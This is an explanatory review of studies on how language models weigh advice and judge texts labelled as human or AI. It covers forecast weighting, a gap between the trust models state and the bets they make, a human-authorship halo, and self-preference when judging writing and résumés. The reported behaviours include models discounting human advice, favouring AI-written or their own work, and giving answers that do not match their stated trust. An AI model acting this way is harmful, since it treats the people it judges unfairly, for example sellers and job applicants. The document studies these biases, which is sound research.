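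Researchers can measure how much weight a decision maker actually gives to advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a common measure, which divides the change in the estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. If a model first estimates 60 days, hears advice of 40 and revises its estimate to 56, it has moved 4 days out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.2. In that study's forecasting task, people gave an estimated weight of 0.55 to a human expert, 0.55 to a personal AI and 0.65 to a company's AI, with wide margins of error.

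### Forecasts labelled human or machine

In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4 combine two forecasts into one by giving them weights that added up to 100. They labelled each forecast as coming from a human, a machine learning algorithm or an unidentified source, and showed GPT-4 how both sources had done in the previous round. Compared with the unidentified label, the human label lowered a forecast's weight by 1.5 points when both sources were similarly inaccurate and by 1.2 points when both were similarly accurate. The machine label made no significant difference in either case.

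These effects are small, though they may understate the difference in direct comparisons, because Feng and colleagues also included pairs in which both forecasts had the same label, and the average weight in those pairs is 50 whatever the label. Some difference in GPT-4's weights might even be warranted, because one round of results is weak evidence of a source's accuracy, and it could be reasonable to expect algorithms to forecast better than people.

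The paper also concludes that GPT-4 punished human errors more severely, but its own estimates don't support this. For each extra unit of error in the previous round, the weight GPT-4 gave a source fell by 0.063 points more for humans, and 0.075 points more for machines, than for unidentified sources. GPT-4's stated trust was also a poor guide to its choices. When both sources were fairly accurate, it reported less trust in humans and machines than in unidentified sources, but gave significantly less weight only to humans.

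Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a much larger difference between stated trust and choices. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

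Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on the next prediction of one or the other. One source had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The human was the better source half of the time, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on each equally often. Instead, the models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks.

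The researchers repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often models bet on the better source in a typical task, calculated from the study's statistical estimates.

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 test | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 test | 68% | 97% |
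| Smaller models, 2026 test | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 test | 96% | over 99% |

The records were equally good under both labels, so a difference in quality can't explain the 2024 results. When Bo and colleagues called both sources algorithms in two of the tasks, the models as a group didn't consistently favour either one. The words "human" and "algorithm" must have caused the results.

A strong earlier belief could justify some of these bets. Suppose a model expects algorithms to be right 80 percent of the time and human experts 60 percent. After seeing the human get nine out of ten right and the algorithm five, it should still bet on the algorithm if it gives each of those expectations more weight than 20 observed predictions. But the models had just said that they trusted the human experts more, so this defence requires that they believed the opposite.

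In the 2026 test, the models' bets had become much fairer, and the remaining tilt towards algorithms was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Their stated trust, however, had shifted towards algorithms. The average ratings were now nearly equal, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. Judged by stated trust alone, the models would have seemed to have become less favourable to people.

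Models can also give advice too much weight. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong draft answer to questions they could answer correctly on their own. GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer in 27 percent of cases when the draft came from "a teammate", 25 percent when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28 percent when it had no label. Without a draft, it answered wrongly in 2 percent. The results show that a model can accept bad advice almost regardless of its stated source, although none of the labels mentioned a human.

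### Texts labelled human or AI

Models often judge writing more favourably when it is labelled as human. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the intended style.

| Labels | Models choosing the AI passage | People choosing the AI passage |
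|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% |
| Correct | 30% | 48% |
| Swapped | 64% | 62% |

The passages were the same each time, so the changes came from the labels rather than the quality of the writing. The models had no overall preference when they didn't know who wrote each passage, so by their own blind judgements the label was no evidence of quality. The labels still shifted their choices by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect.

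The effect is much smaller in other tasks. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on political and health topics. Attributing a statement to "a person" instead of a language model changed the average rating by less than a point out of 100. Attributing it to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, by about 6 points in DeepSeek's model, so how the person is described can matter more than whether the source is a person or a language model.

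In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon grade the same texts under different filenames. On 90 texts written by AI, all three gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower, out of 10, when the filename contained an AI's name instead of a person's. But on four texts that Popov had written, Claude gave higher marks when the filename contained an AI's name. The effect also varied between texts. Compared with a neutral filename, a rival AI's name raised Claude's mark for one text by 0.77 points and lowered it for another by 0.11.

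### A preference for text written by AI

Models often prefer AI writing when they aren't told who wrote what. In *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose which item to buy or recommend. The researchers also asked 13 research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written each description.

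| Item | Author of the AI text | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues count only the difference between models' and people's preferences as bias, arguing that people would also prefer the AI texts if those texts were better. The difference is very large for products and smaller for papers and films. Only about six people judged each kind of item, and people's taste is an imperfect measure of quality, since a model might respond to useful details that a quick reader misses.

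The study compared human and AI descriptions of the same item, but it did not always control what information they contained. For products, the AI wrote from a list of features taken from the human description. For films, it received only the title and year, so its summary could contain different information. The product results are therefore the best evidence of a preference for style. Choosing the AI text did not get the buyer a worse product, because both texts described the same one. A preference for AI text would do harm when different products compete and a seller who writes without AI loses sales to one who uses it.

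The results also don't show that models recognise and favour their own work. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently.

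Such a preference may matter most in hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines models that screen résumés. According to its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to those written by humans, with a bias of 68 to 88 percent even when the researchers controlled for content quality.

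In other tasks, much of a model's preference for its own work may be a correct judgement of quality. In a 2025 study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, strong models doing tasks with checkable answers mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the effect of writing style by having ten models judge lists of story elements chosen from a fixed set. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the lists and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same marks, the rest no longer favoured their own lists. But labelling a list "your own selection" instead of another language model's raised its mark by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had chosen it. Some models may therefore mark down both human work and other AIs' work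 because it isn't their own.

### Do the models that expect less of human players also discount their advice?

No study seems to have measured both in one experiment. But several models were tested in Kim's guessing game and in Bo and colleagues' bets, and their results don't fit Kim's suggestion well.

In the guessing game, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku typically made the same guess against humans and AIs, yet both clearly favoured algorithms in the 2024 bets. GPT-4 Turbo guessed 20 against humans and 15 against other AIs, but usually bet on whichever source had the better record. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made guesses that differed by 11 to 22 points between human and AI opponents. All four were among the six models in the 2026 test, where models bet on the human more than 90 percent of the time when the human had the better record.

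If a large gap in the game led models to discount people, we would expect the opposite result. The evidence is still weak, because it covers only seven models and because better reasoning could explain both why newer models adjust their guesses and why they read the records correctly. The bets also asked models to choose between two outside sources, while Kim's concern is that models will prefer their own judgement to a person's.

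A direct test would measure how much weight a model gives to people's forecasts on another subject, where researchers know how accurate both the people and the model are. The researchers could then show the model that the same people guess lower in the guessing game than it predicted. If the model discounts people's advice because it rates their play poorly, it should then give their forecasts more weight, even though it has received no new evidence about how well they forecast.
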